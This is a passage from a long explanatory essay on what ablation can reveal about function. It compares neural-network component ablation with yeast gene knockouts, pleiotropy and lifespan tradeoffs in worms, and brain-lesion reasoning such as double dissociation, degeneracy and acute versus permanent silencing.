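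In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, question how unified the J-space is. The Jacobian lens selects directions for their influence on later words, so their unusual influence isn't surprising. They might influence the output by many separate routes and have little else in common. Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but want more evidence that these form a single system. In a search for shared variables, the individual directions matter more than whether they form a single system. Swapping France for China shows that several tasks can depend on one direction, even if the directions for "France" and "nine" are unrelated.

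### Hubs and tradeoffs

A hub such as the direction for "Spanish" is a shared variable, but all the tasks that use it work best with the same value. The same was true of *a* mod 29 for both tasks in the circuit-probing experiment. Removing a hub harms many tasks at once, but no adjustment to it would improve one task while harming another.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, described by Dehaene and colleagues, comes closer to a tradeoff. They gave the model a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, one passage described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and they asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, which hurt naming and helped avoidance. Removing it in the earlier layers barely affected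 naming but made the model say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country, so testing only naming would have made the early direction look unimportant.

The direction in the later layers has opposite effects on the two tasks, but the model can adjust it to the instruction, so it doesn't need one value for both. A model has to compromise when it can't determine which value a case requires. For example, a reward model may be unable to distinguish a harmless prompt that looks alarming from a harmful one.

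A hub with limited capacity could also create tradeoffs between tasks. If the J-space can hold only a few concepts, a concept needed for one task may displace a concept needed for another. Dehaene and colleagues report that the model's performance fell moderately when it had to maintain a concept while doing arithmetic. The tradeoff variable would then be each task's share of the space rather than any of the concepts stored there.

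### A procedure for finding tradeoff variables

None of these studies set out to vary a component gradually and measure two objectives at each value, but together they supply the parts of such an experiment:

1. Starting from the same pretrained network, train one model on objective A, one on objective B and one on both.
2. Choose tests that reward opposite tendencies, such as refusing and answering, and report each score separately. At the end of training, the effects of a small change can cancel in the total.
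3. Divide the candidate components into those important for both objectives, those important only for A and those important only for B. Test each group in the mixed model, along with random groups that match it in size, layer and average activation.
4. Move each group in both directions from its normal value, in small steps, and measure both scores at every step.
5. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in the search.

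The specialists give the fourth step a natural scale. For each prompt, a researcher can record a component's value in the model trained on A, h_A, and in the model trained on B, h_B, and set the mixed model's component to

v(t) = (1 − t) h_A + t h_B

for values of t from 0 to 1. This resembles the dose that Ahmad and colleagues used, except that the two ends represent two objectives instead of two answers.

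The changes in the two scores then distinguish several kinds of component.

| Component moved one way: A, B | Component moved the other way: A, B | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, worse | Worse, worse | A hub that both objectives need at its present value |
| Better, worse | Worse, better | A tradeoff variable |
| Better, better | Worse, worse | A shared variable that training has left at a poor value |
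| Worse, unchanged | Worse, unchanged | Specific to A |

Zero ablation tests only one of the two directions, so it can't distinguish a component of the kind in the second row from one that only happens to help one task when it is damaged. This limit applies to the harmless-only neurons in the reward models. Removing them moved refusing and answering in opposite directions, but the reverse change is still untested.

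Researchers can also narrow the search before any intervention by comparing the specialists. In the toy network with components a, b and s, training on A alone would set s to 1, training on B alone would set it to 0, and training on both sets it to 0.5. Component a would have the same value in the A specialist and the mixed model. They could therefore look for components that differ between the specialists and have an intermediate value in the mixed model. Many components will meet this condition only because separately trained networks drift apart, so each candidate would still need the test in both directions.

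The candidates should include directions as well as neurons, because a tradeoff variable may be spread over many neurons. A reasonable first direction to try would be the average difference between the two specialists' activations on the same prompts.

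## Gene knockouts and evolutionary tradeoffs

A gene knockout is the closest thing in biology to zero ablation. Researchers disable one gene and compare the organism with the normal form (the wild type). They attribute any difference in growth, shape or another observable trait (a phenotype) to the disabled gene. If the knockout grows more slowly than the wild type, the organism needs the gene for normal growth in the conditions tested.

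The largest body of such evidence comes from baker's yeast. In 2002, a group of laboratories released a collection of about 5,000 yeast strains, each missing a different gene. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 14,495 published screens of this collection, each measuring a phenotype across many of the strains. Experiments on yeast and other organisms have shown four ways a knockout can mislead. Other genes may do the same job, the test conditions may not require the gene, the organism may adapt to the loss, or the harm may appear in a trait nobody measured.

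### Backup genes

Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, measured how much single knockouts miss because of backups. They used a 619-gene computer model of yeast metabolism that calculates the fastest growth the cell's chemical reactions allow. Deleting a gene removes the reactions that depend on it, and the model then recalculates the maximum. They deleted each gene on its own, then deleted genes in many random orders to estimate each gene's Shapley value. They did this for growth and for the production of each of 41 substances a cell needs, such as amino acids and lipids.

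| What was counted | Single knockouts | Multiple knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that contribute to growth | 131 | 215 |
| Genes that contribute to at least one substance | 148 | 341 |
| Links between a gene and a substance | 970 | over 2,600 |

For growth, the paper reports that single knockouts miss at least 33 per cent of the genes, and the counts in the table give 39 per cent. But the missed genes contributed little, since the 101 genes that each stopped growth when removed alone accounted for about 95 per cent of the total contribution.

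Single knockouts did much worse for individual substances, missing more than half of the genes and over 60 per cent of the links. For some substances, they found only a fifth of the contributing genes, which together provided only 40 per cent of the contribution. Deutscher and colleagues explain that growth requires every substance, so a gene that is indispensable for any one of them is indispensable for growth. Measuring functions separately helps to reveal tradeoffs, but redundancy can then hide more genes from single knockouts.

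The model probably overstates how well a real cell copes with deletions, because it finds the best possible set of reactions after each one. Deutscher and colleagues acknowledge that such models tend to be too optimistic. However, laboratory experiments have found many backups too. Earlier researchers tested about 600,000 pairs of yeast genes and found about 4,000 pairs whose joint loss killed or weakened the cell. Almost all of the roughly 1,000 genes in these pairs were dispensable individually. Deleting pairs isn't always enough, since measuring genes' contributions accurately in the model sometimes required deleting up to ten genes at once.

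### Growth conditions

About 80 per cent of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, which supplies most of what a cell needs. But in 2008, researchers ran 1,144 growth tests that exposed the deletion strains to various chemicals and other stresses. In at least one condition, 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth.

Turco and colleagues similarly found that virtually every gene had a strong phenotype in at least one screen. They defined "strong" as more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain in the same screen. One such result among thousands is weak evidence, because noise with a normal distribution would cross that threshold in about 0.27 per cent of screens. But many of the effects are repeatable. In eight independent screens for strains that couldn't grow on glycerol, an average of 71 per cent of the strains found in any one screen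 appeared in at least five of the eight.

The median gene had a strong phenotype in only 0.6 per cent of screens. A researcher who tested such a gene in ten randomly chosen screens would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding no strong phenotype. Similarly, an ablation that has no effect on one set of prompts may have a large effect on another, so the choice of prompts limits what a researcher can conclude about a component's importance.

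### Adaptation after a knockout

Yeast cells divide every few hours, and a strain that lacks a gene can acquire mutations that partly make up for the loss. The surviving cells then differ from the wild type in more than the deleted gene. Teng and Hardwick (2014), in *Genome evolution in yeast reveals connections between rare mutations in human cancers*, summarise experiments in which they and their colleagues looked for such mutations.

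Teng and Hardwick grew several colonies from each strain, each from a single cell, and compared how the colonies responded to heat. The Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Gene Knockouts May Not Be So Clean After All* (2013) reports that 105 of 250 knockout strains had at least one colony that responded differently from the others, while none of 26 wild-type isolates did. From this and a second test, Teng and Hardwick estimate that about 75 per cent of non-essential gene deletions had led to a second mutation with a substantial effect.

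The original deletions probably favoured these later mutations. The researchers examined 40 pairs of strains in which the same gene had been deleted independently. In 26 pairs, both strains had developed the same altered phenotype, and in 15 of those, the mutations responsible were in the same gene or group of cooperating genes. Such repetition would be very unlikely if the mutations had accumulated by chance as laboratories copied and stored the strains.

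Second mutations don't necessarily invalidate earlier work on the collection. Turco and colleagues compared strains with and without evidence of these mutations and found that the mutations raised the relative risk of assigning the wrong function to a gene by no more than 3 per cent. A second mutation can change a strain's response to one stress without changing the overall pattern that researchers use to infer the missing gene's function. A deletion can also mislead researchers when the strain hasn't adapted. *From beer to breadboards* warns that yeast genes lie so close together that deleting one occasionally damages its neighbour.

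Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, observed the adaptation directly. They took 187 slow-growing knockout strains and kept four populations of each for about 400 generations. Growth rate, their measure of fitness, rose by an average of 23 per cent in the knockouts and 5 per cent in the wild type. In 68 per cent of the knockout strains, at least one population improved disproportionately more than the wild type.

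Szamecz and colleagues measured gene activity in eight recovered strains and found that typically only 10 to 30 per cent of the genes whose activity had changed after the deletion moved significantly back towards their original level. They also tested recovered populations in 14 environments and found that fitness had improved in 52 per cent of cases but declined in 8 per cent. In *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026) studied yeast that had compensated for a defect in cell polarity, the process that gives a cell distinct ends. The yeast could tolerate the loss of some other genes better than before and the loss of others worse. Some of those genes had no clear connection to polarity.

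### Knockouts and knockdowns

An organism can also compensate without acquiring a new mutation. In genetic compensation, changes in the RNA or protein from other genes make up for a gene's lost function. RNA is the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) compares knockouts with knockdowns. A knockout is meant to abolish a gene's function, usually by changing its DNA. A knockdown reduces the amount of working RNA or protein, often while leaving the gene intact.

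One well-studied case is *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels. Knocking it down in zebrafish causes severe vessel defects, but most knockout fish have no obvious defects. Toxicity or effects on other genes from the chemical used for the knockdown could not explain the severe defects, because the same chemical caused minor defects or none when injected into fish that already lacked *egfl7*. The knockout fish made more Emilins, a related group of proteins, but the knockdown fish did not.

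Compensation can begin in more than one way:

- In mice, the protein RPL22 normally suppresses a related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Knocking out *Rpl22* removes the suppression, and the related gene takes over. This is an example of what Mueller calls preemption.
- Mouse cells without β-actin, a protein that helps to give cells their shape, make more γ-actin. When researchers restored β-actin, the extra γ-actin remained. El-Brolosy and Stainier take this as evidence that the trigger was the mutation or its faulty RNA, not the loss of the protein's function.

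Self-repair in language models can work like the first case, but the second has no obvious equivalent, because zeroing an activation leaves no damaged gene or RNA for the rest of the network to respond to.

Knockouts and knockdowns can also disagree because the knockdown has unintended effects. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* cites an estimate that the two methods disagree in about 80 per cent of zebrafish cases, but some of these knockdowns may have affected the wrong genes. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* applied the same kind of test as the *egfl7* researchers to fruit flies, and suggests that unintended effects of the knockdown, not compensation, may explain why the flies stopped developing.

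### Long-lived worms

A mutation's disadvantage can also go unnoticed when the gene has no backup and the organism doesn't adapt. According to laboratory data in *Beyond R 0*, the roundworm *C. elegans* lives 14.3 days on average, but worms with a mutation in the gene *daf-2* live 30.3 days. The mutation reduces the gene's activity without eliminating it. Some of these worms seemed to grow and reproduce normally, so it was unclear why natural selection had not made the mutation common.

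*Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Jenkins, McColl and Lithgow, 2004) reports that *daf-2* mutants looked healthy but had much lower fitness than the wild type when tested by laboratory natural selection. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) reports that *daf-2* mutants have 18 to 23 per cent fewer offspring. When the mutants competed with wild-type worms, they died out within four generations on a constant food supply and within three when food came in pulses.

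The mutants' lower fertility can't easily explain such a rapid loss. If half the worms were mutants at the start and each mutant had 20 per cent fewer offspring than a normal worm, mutants would still make up 29 per cent of the population after four generations. Austad and Hoffman point out that the reduction comes early in life, when it matters most, because early offspring soon have offspring of their own. A count of each worm's total offspring would understate this disadvantage.

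*Evolution of lifespan in C. elegans* (Walker, McColl and colleagues, 2000) examined another long-lived mutant, with a mutation in *age-1*, a gene in the same signalling pathway as *daf-2*. The mutation greatly extends life. The mutants did as well as the wild type when food was plentiful, but they were less fit during cycles of starvation.

In *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014) repeated the *age-1* competition experiment with added heat. They started each population with two worms of each type and followed the mutation's frequency for 24 days. Some populations stayed at 20°C, while others spent three separate days at 27°C or 30°C.

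| Temperature | Unlimited food | Limited food |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20°C | No clear change in mutants | Mutants declined |
| Periods at 27°C | No clear change in mutants | Mutants declined |
| Periods at 30°C | Mutants increased rapidly | Mutants declined |

Worms do better with normal *age-1* activity when food is limited, but with lower activity in intense heat when food is plentiful. The gene therefore resembles a tradeoff variable, although the experiment compared only two versions of it. A researcher who tested only well-fed worms at 20°C would have seen that lower activity lengthened life, and would have seen no disadvantage.

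The harm from reducing *daf-2* activity also depends on timing. *Experimentally reduced insulin/IGF‐1 signaling in adulthood extends lifespan of parents* describes an earlier experiment in which Dillin and colleagues knocked down the gene at different ages. Reducing its activity early in life lowered early reproduction. Reducing it only in adulthood did not, and the worms still lived twice as long. The tradeoff therefore arises when the gene's activity has to stay the same throughout life. If the activity could change with age, the worm could reproduce normally and live longer, just as the toy network with s as a switch could keep both of its losses at zero.

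### How many traits a gene affects

Pleiotropy occurs when one gene or mutation affects several traits. It is antagonistic when some of the effects are beneficial and others harmful. In 1957, the biologist George Williams proposed that ageing results partly from genes that improve survival or reproduction early in life but do harm later. Natural selection can favour such genes because early reproduction contributes more to fitness than later reproduction.

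Austad and Hoffman conclude that antagonistic pleiotropy is common and perhaps universal among genes that affect ageing, because researchers have usually found a disadvantage when they looked seriously for one. But they also report that 65 per cent of long-lived yeast knockouts had lower fitness than the wild type in direct competition, which leaves about a third without a demonstrated disadvantage. These strains might have a disadvantage in another environment, as the *age-1* worms did. However, if researchers can always propose another environment, failing to find a disadvantage can never refute the claim that every such gene has one.

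Biologists also dispute how widespread pleiotropy is, partly because the answer depends on how they count traits. In the yeast data that Turco and colleagues collected, the share of screens in which a gene had a strong phenotype ranged from almost 0 to 31 per cent, with a median of 0.6 per cent. By this measure, only a few genes affect many traits.

Even the high counts may reflect a single function. Yeast strains that couldn't make the amino acid tryptophan, or the substance from which yeast makes it, were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals. Turco and colleagues suggest that these chemicals interfere, directly or indirectly, with the cell's uptake or use of tryptophan. If so, the genes affect over a thousand measured traits through the cell's need for tryptophan. Similarly, a network component whose ablation lowers 20 benchmark scores may have one function that all 20 benchmarks require.

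Counting the substances affected by single knockouts can also miss pleiotropy. In the metabolic model, single knockouts linked each contributing gene to an average of 6.6 substances. Multiple knockouts raised this average only to about 7.6, but more than doubled the number of genes linked to any substance. Single knockouts had therefore entirely missed many genes that contributed to several substances, as well as minor roles of the genes they did find.

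### How differences between animals can hide a tradeoff

Biologists often study tradeoffs by comparing individuals instead of disabling genes. Austad and Hoffman report, for example, that Western gulls that start breeding early in life have a higher risk of death than those that start later. A negative correlation between reproduction and survival suggests a tradeoff, but a tradeoff can exist even when the correlation is positive.

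Van Noordwijk and de Jong's 1986 model explains how animals that reproduce more can also survive better, despite a tradeoff between the two. Each animal acquires a quantity of resources, such as food, and divides it between reproduction and survival. Suppose one animal acquires 10 units and uses 5 for each purpose, while another acquires 20 and uses 12 for reproduction and 8 for survival. The second animal does better at both, even though each unit an animal uses for reproduction is unavailable for its survival.

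The pattern across a population depends on which varies more, acquisition or allocation. Let A be the amount that an animal acquires and b the share it spends on reproduction, so that R = bA and S = (1 − b)A. If A and b vary independently, and m is the average of b, then

Cov(R, S) = m(1 − m) × Var(A) − Var(b) × average of A².

Var(A) and Var(b) measure how much A and b vary between animals. The covariance Cov(R, S) is positive when animals with high R tend to have high S. Variation in acquisition raises the covariance, and variation in allocation lowers it.

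| Units acquired | Share spent on reproduction | Reproduction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |

In this population the covariance between reproduction and survival is 6.19 − 0.63 = 5.56, and the correlation is about +0.82. But the correlation is −1 within the pair of animals that have 10 units and within the pair that have 20.

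Genetic correlations, which biologists estimate by comparing relatives, help separate inherited differences from the effects of an animal's surroundings. If the relatives of animals that reproduce a lot tend to die young, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both traits. But animals can also inherit differences in their ability to acquire resources, and these can hide a tradeoff just as differences in food supply can.

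The same problem would affect comparisons between trained networks. A large reward model might recognise both harmful and harmless requests better than a small one, even if each model has a threshold that trades one kind of error for the other. A researcher would find the threshold by changing it within one model rather than by correlating scores across models.

### Selection and manipulation

In a selection experiment, biologists control for many generations which animals survive or breed, and record which other traits change. For *Experimental evolution of aging, growth, and reproduction in fruitflies* (2000), Stearns, Ackermann and colleagues exposed populations of flies to higher or lower death rates. Flies in the populations with higher death rates evolved to become adults earlier and at a smaller size, reach peak egg production sooner and live shorter lives.

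This method can reveal a tradeoff even if nobody knows which genes are responsible, but only if researchers measure the right traits. Austad and Hoffman describe experiments in which other researchers selected fruit flies for late reproduction. In one, the flies lived longer but reproduced less when young. In another, they lived longer without reproducing less when young, but their larvae competed less well than larvae from flies selected for early reproduction. Measuring only lifespan and egg production would not have revealed this second tradeoff.

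The closest equivalent for a network would be to train copies further on one objective and measure their performance on the other. One drawback, illustrated by the yeast that evolved after a knockout, is that further training could change many components at once and leave the source of the tradeoff unclear.

Manipulating a trait directly gives clearer evidence. For example, a biologist can move eggs between birds' nests so that some parents raise more chicks than they otherwise would and others raise fewer. If parents with extra chicks survive less well and parents with fewer survive better, the number of chicks affects the balance between reproduction and survival. Choosing the nests at random prevents differences in acquisition from hiding the effect. In the worked example, shifting one unit from reproduction to survival would change the first animal from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, and shifting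 one the other way would change it to 6 and 4. Either change would reveal the tradeoff that comparing the animals hid.

The two outcomes have to be measured separately. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (Chaturvedi, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which a string of zeros and ones represents an organism's genes. The string passes through several layers of simple units, each of which takes a majority vote of three inputs, and the last layer represents the organism's traits. Chaturvedi calculated fitness as a weighted sum of two traits, using either a pair that tended to conflict or a pair that had not been chosen for conflict.

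She then changed one gene at a time in 1,000 random gene strings for each of 20 versions of the network. Most changes had no effect on total fitness, and the distribution of effects looked almost identical with and without the tradeoff. A researcher who saw only this distribution couldn't tell whether the two traits conflicted. Because the strings were random, this result, unlike the one from the toy network trained to a compromise, didn't depend on the system having reached an optimum.

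### Importance and specificity in gene rankings

Studies of natural variation can also favour genes that mainly affect the trait being studied over genes that affect it more. Spence and colleagues (2025) argued this about studies that compare people with different genetic variants and rank genes by how strongly they are associated with a trait.

Suppose new variants that disable a gene appear at rate μ, and natural selection removes a fraction s of them in each generation. Their frequency settles at about μ/s. If such a variant changes trait A by an amount a, its contribution to the variation in A is roughly proportional to its frequency multiplied by a². Now suppose that selection against the variant is proportional to the sum of its squared effects on all traits. Then

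contribution to the variation in A ∝ a² / (sum of squared effects on all traits).

| Gene | Effect on trait A | Effect on another trait | Relative contribution to variation in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16/80 = 0.2 |

Disabling gene 2 affects trait A twice as much as disabling gene 1, but gene 1 contributes five times as much to the variation in A and would tend to rank higher. Variants that disable gene 2 also affect the other trait, so selection keeps them rare. The ranking therefore favours the gene specific to A over the gene more important for A.

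A knockout experiment avoids this bias because the researcher disables both genes, however common each is in the population, and can rank them by the size of their effect on A. Ablation avoids it in the same way. But researchers reintroduce the bias if they then discard components that affect other functions, as they do when searching for a double dissociation.

### How networks differ from organisms

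When a mouse lacks a gene from conception, its cells can adjust while the body is forming. The mouse therefore resembles a network trained without a component more than one damaged after training. Training without a component and removing it afterward can give very different results, as they did for DETR's encoder. A knockdown in an adult is closer to ablation, although the animal's cells can still change which genes they use.

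An ablated network can't learn from the damage or form new connections if its weights stay fixed, although its later activations may change in ways that produce self-repair. The second mutations found in yeast are therefore no reason to distrust ablation of a frozen network. They matter when developers train a damaged network further, because it may recover its performance by a different mechanism, as most of the yeast did.

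Neural network researchers can also restore an ablated component exactly, repeat the test on an identical copy, and set the component to values above and below its normal value. They can therefore measure how two objectives change over a range of values. Geneticists rarely have that much control and have often had to infer a tradeoff from a few versions of a gene.

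## Brain lesions and what they can prove

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, have even less control over their experiments than geneticists. They can't choose where a stroke damages a patient's brain, and few patients take tests beforehand. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, call such evidence only quasi-experimental, because a problem the patient already had may explain part of a deficit. But the idea of double dissociation comes from this field, and neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what it proves.

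### The case for double dissociation

The standard example concerns two brain areas that nineteenth-century doctors linked to language. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern "double dissociation" in 1955. He worried that a single deficit might show only that one task was easier to disrupt.

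After removing parts of rats' brains, Karl Lashley concluded that the amount of cortex lost mattered more than its location, and that intact cortex could take over any function from an injured region. If he had been right, lesions of equal size should have had equal effects, and double dissociations should have been rare. But *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) reports that a later analysis of some of Lashley's data found that damage to the parietal cortex impaired rats in mazes regardless of the lesion's volume. From 1950 on, researchers also described many patients with narrow deficits, such as an inability to recognise faces.

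These cases encouraged the idea that the mind consists of modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a module as an inborn system that handles one kind of input, uses only its own information and works without help from general-purpose processes. Tim Shallice, who did much to develop the logic of double dissociation, thought this definition too rigid. According to Ramminger and colleagues, he preferred a looser one, in which two systems differ if one can still work without the other, perhaps less well, and if a change that helps or hinders one need not affect the other in the same way. Two systems that meet this condition can still share many parts.

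### Why opposite deficits don't prove separate modules

Researchers who infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damaging it usually assume that the undamaged parts go on working as before. Martha Farah called this the locality assumption in 1994 and argued that it often fails. Some patients lose more knowledge of living things than of man-made objects, and others show the reverse. Farah and James McClelland had reproduced both patterns in a network that had one group of units for what things look like and another for what they do, but no separate stores for the two categories. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, whose descriptions depended more on appearance. It also made the network worse at retrieving what living things do, because the intact units for that knowledge had lost support from the visual units.

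In 2000, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell tested the assumption by simulating damage to a network based on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Every conventional way of inferring function from damage, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. The researchers did recover the right functions in a much simpler network, using a formal method that also took its connections into account.

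Connections can also hide a part's influence completely. In *Neurobiological reduction*, Parker (2022) describes a circuit in which a neuron x₂ inhibits two others, y₁ and y₂, while y₂ also inhibits y₁. If y₂ = 8 − x₂ and y₁ = 12 − x₂ − y₂, then when x₂ is 3, y₂ is 5 and y₁ is 4. Silencing x₂ raises y₂ to 8, but y₁ stays at 4 because the extra inhibition from y₂ exactly replaces the inhibition lost from x₂. A researcher who recorded only y₁ would conclude that x₂ had no influence on it.

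A stroke can damage several brain regions at once, because one artery may supply them all. Suppose region P does a job, its neighbour Q does not, and most strokes that damage Q also damage P. Patients with damage to Q will then tend to do the job badly. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* describes this problem and notes that statistical methods that consider many regions together can reduce it. Researchers who ablate artificial networks can avoid it by damaging a single component.

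In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner objected more generally that a single quantity can produce a double dissociation if increasing it improves one score and worsens the other, as the smoke alarm's threshold does. They proposed a stricter test, reversed association, which requires at least three conditions, such as an intact system and two different lesions. The two scores must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each score always rises or always falls as that quantity increases. A reversed association is therefore evidence of at least two underlying quantities, though not of modules.

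### Functional parts without places

Ptak and colleagues defend lesion studies by arguing that these studies have mainly revealed which functional parts make up an ability, not where those parts are. Many researchers paid little attention to the exact site of the damage, and some studied patients with diffuse damage. Fodor, too, argued for functional modules and never claimed that each one occupied a single area.

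This answers objections about location, but some objections concern the functions themselves. Plaut's reading network and the one that Farah and McClelland built had separate parts, but not the ones the deficits suggested. Researchers also have to decide which behaviour counts as a function. In *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, Frisch (2014) revives an argument by Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated brain-injured soldiers after the First World War. Some patients can say a word in conversation or while swearing but can't produce it when asked to name a picture, so failing to name the picture would not show that the patient had lost the word.

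Goldstein also observed that a lesion hardly ever abolishes one ability and leaves all others intact. Ramminger and colleagues point out that both sides can explain this. A defender of modules can say that the lesion damaged more than one module, and a critic can count the same case as evidence against modules. To make the dispute testable, researchers would have to state in advance how much damage to other abilities would refute the claim that the modules are separate.

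### Degeneracy

Degeneracy makes it harder still to match functions to parts. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, quoted in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019), define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. They reserve "redundancy" for identical elements that do so. Degenerate elements may also do different things in other contexts. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a right-handed person who might lift a cup equally well with either hand but be unable to write with the left.

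Neuroscientists once hoped to find the brain areas both necessary and sufficient for a task. According to Genon and colleagues, lesions would identify the necessary areas and brain imaging the sufficient ones. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that degeneracy undermines this plan. If either of two systems can support a task, neither is necessary. A scan may show both systems at work, or only the one that a particular person uses, so it doesn't identify a minimal sufficient set either. Genon and colleagues report the conclusion that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour.

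The eye-movement system in animals needs at least one of two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, but neither is necessary on its own. Electrical stimulation of either area evokes rapid eye movements, and each has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that produce them. *Methods matter*, a guide to interference techniques, reports that permanently removing either area causes only temporary deficits, whereas removing both causes lasting ones.

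A part can also seem sufficient when it isn't. Parker describes a neuron that excites three others, and all four send signals to an output neuron. Suppose the output neuron fires only when it receives four units of input, one from each. Activating the first neuron makes the output neuron fire, and silencing it stops the firing, so it passes both tests. But it supplies only a quarter of the input, and activating it wouldn't make the output neuron fire if one of the others were missing.

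Degeneracy, in which different structures can perform the same function, is easy to confuse with compensation, which is a change that makes up for a loss, such as the increased activity of related genes in some knockout animals. Rathour and Narayanan warn against treating a deficit after a removal as evidence that a system isn't degenerate. Two animals may produce the same behaviour with different mixtures of components, and neither may be able to switch to the other's mixture when it loses a component. Compensation can also cause a deficit if the adjustments that restore one function disturb another.

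Whether a system counts as degenerate also depends on how narrowly a researcher defines its function. Some neurons in the hippocampus resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to inputs at a particular frequency. Rathour and Narayanan explain that either of two kinds of ion channel can produce resonance, which disappears only when both are missing. But if the function is defined as resonating with a particular strength, losing one kind may still matter.

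### Sudden and permanent damage

The measured effect of a lesion also depends on when researchers test the animal. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 0.7 seconds apart. Five rats became much worse at the task when the researchers injected their motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. But rats that had permanently lost motor cortex in an earlier experiment performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days after the lesion. One rat went through both procedures. A small dose of muscimol severely disrupted its movements, but ten days after the researchers destroyed the same area, it pressed the lever as well as before.

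The rats had no chance to practise between the surgery and the test, and their movements kept the same individual form. The usual explanation, that an animal learns a new way to perform the task after a permanent lesion, therefore doesn't work here.

Otchy and colleagues looked for the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of song. When the researchers silenced Nif on both sides with a drug, the birds' songs became as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. When the researchers instead destroyed Nif, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were similar to those before surgery.

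To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of it, HVC's resting activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally again. Birds that had lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC. In a computer model, removing the input from Nif left many HVC neurons unable to fire until they became more excitable, which restored their usual activity. The model correctly predicted that songs would slow down and break off early before recovering, although the researchers don't rule out other mechanisms.

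They conclude that Nif's role in adult song is "permissive" rather than "instructive". HVC needs Nif's activity to work normally from moment to moment, but Nif supplies no information that the song depends on. Silencing Nif therefore disrupts a computation that happens elsewhere.

| Damage | What a deficit shows | What normal performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden silencing | The behaviour depends on the area's present activity, for information or just for support | The other areas can manage at once |
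| Permanent removal, tested later without practice | The brain doesn't recover the behaviour on its own | The other areas can manage after readjusting |
| Permanent removal, tested after practice | Practice can't replace what the area did | The animal may have learned another method |
| Permanent removal before training | The animal needs the area to learn the behaviour | The animal can learn without the area |

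The results for the rats' motor cortex differ between rows because the rats needed it to learn the skill but not to perform it after recovery.

Sudden disturbances don't always have such effects. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light, aimed at the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC, did not disrupt the songs of four birds. The pulses may have been too brief or too weak to matter. Recovery can also be slow. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs took 30 to 90 days to recover, and some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal after that. The yeast strains that evolved after a knockout also recovered without fully returning to their original state.

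Ablating part of a network with fixed weights is like suddenly silencing a brain area, except that the network never recovers, because its later layers can't adjust their excitability. Mean ablation avoids some of this disruption by preserving the component's average activation. In a finch, this would be like silencing Nif while supplying HVC with its usual average excitation. Retraining a network after ablation is like letting an animal practice after a lesion before testing it.

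### A system that many abilities share

The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Brain imaging had linked it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but comparisons of patients with damage to different lobes were inconclusive. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) measured how much of the damage in 80 patients fell within the network. Damage to each of its proposed regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not.

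The frontal and parietal lobes also contain regions that respond specifically to language, so damage to these might have explained the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested this in the same patients:

1. They scanned 63 healthy people during an easy and a hard memory task, and recorded what share of them showed more activity at each point in the brain during the hard one.
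2. They used these shares to weight each patient's lesion. A lesion that covers 10 cm³ where the share is 60 per cent and 20 cm³ where it is 5 per cent has a weighted volume of 7 cm³.
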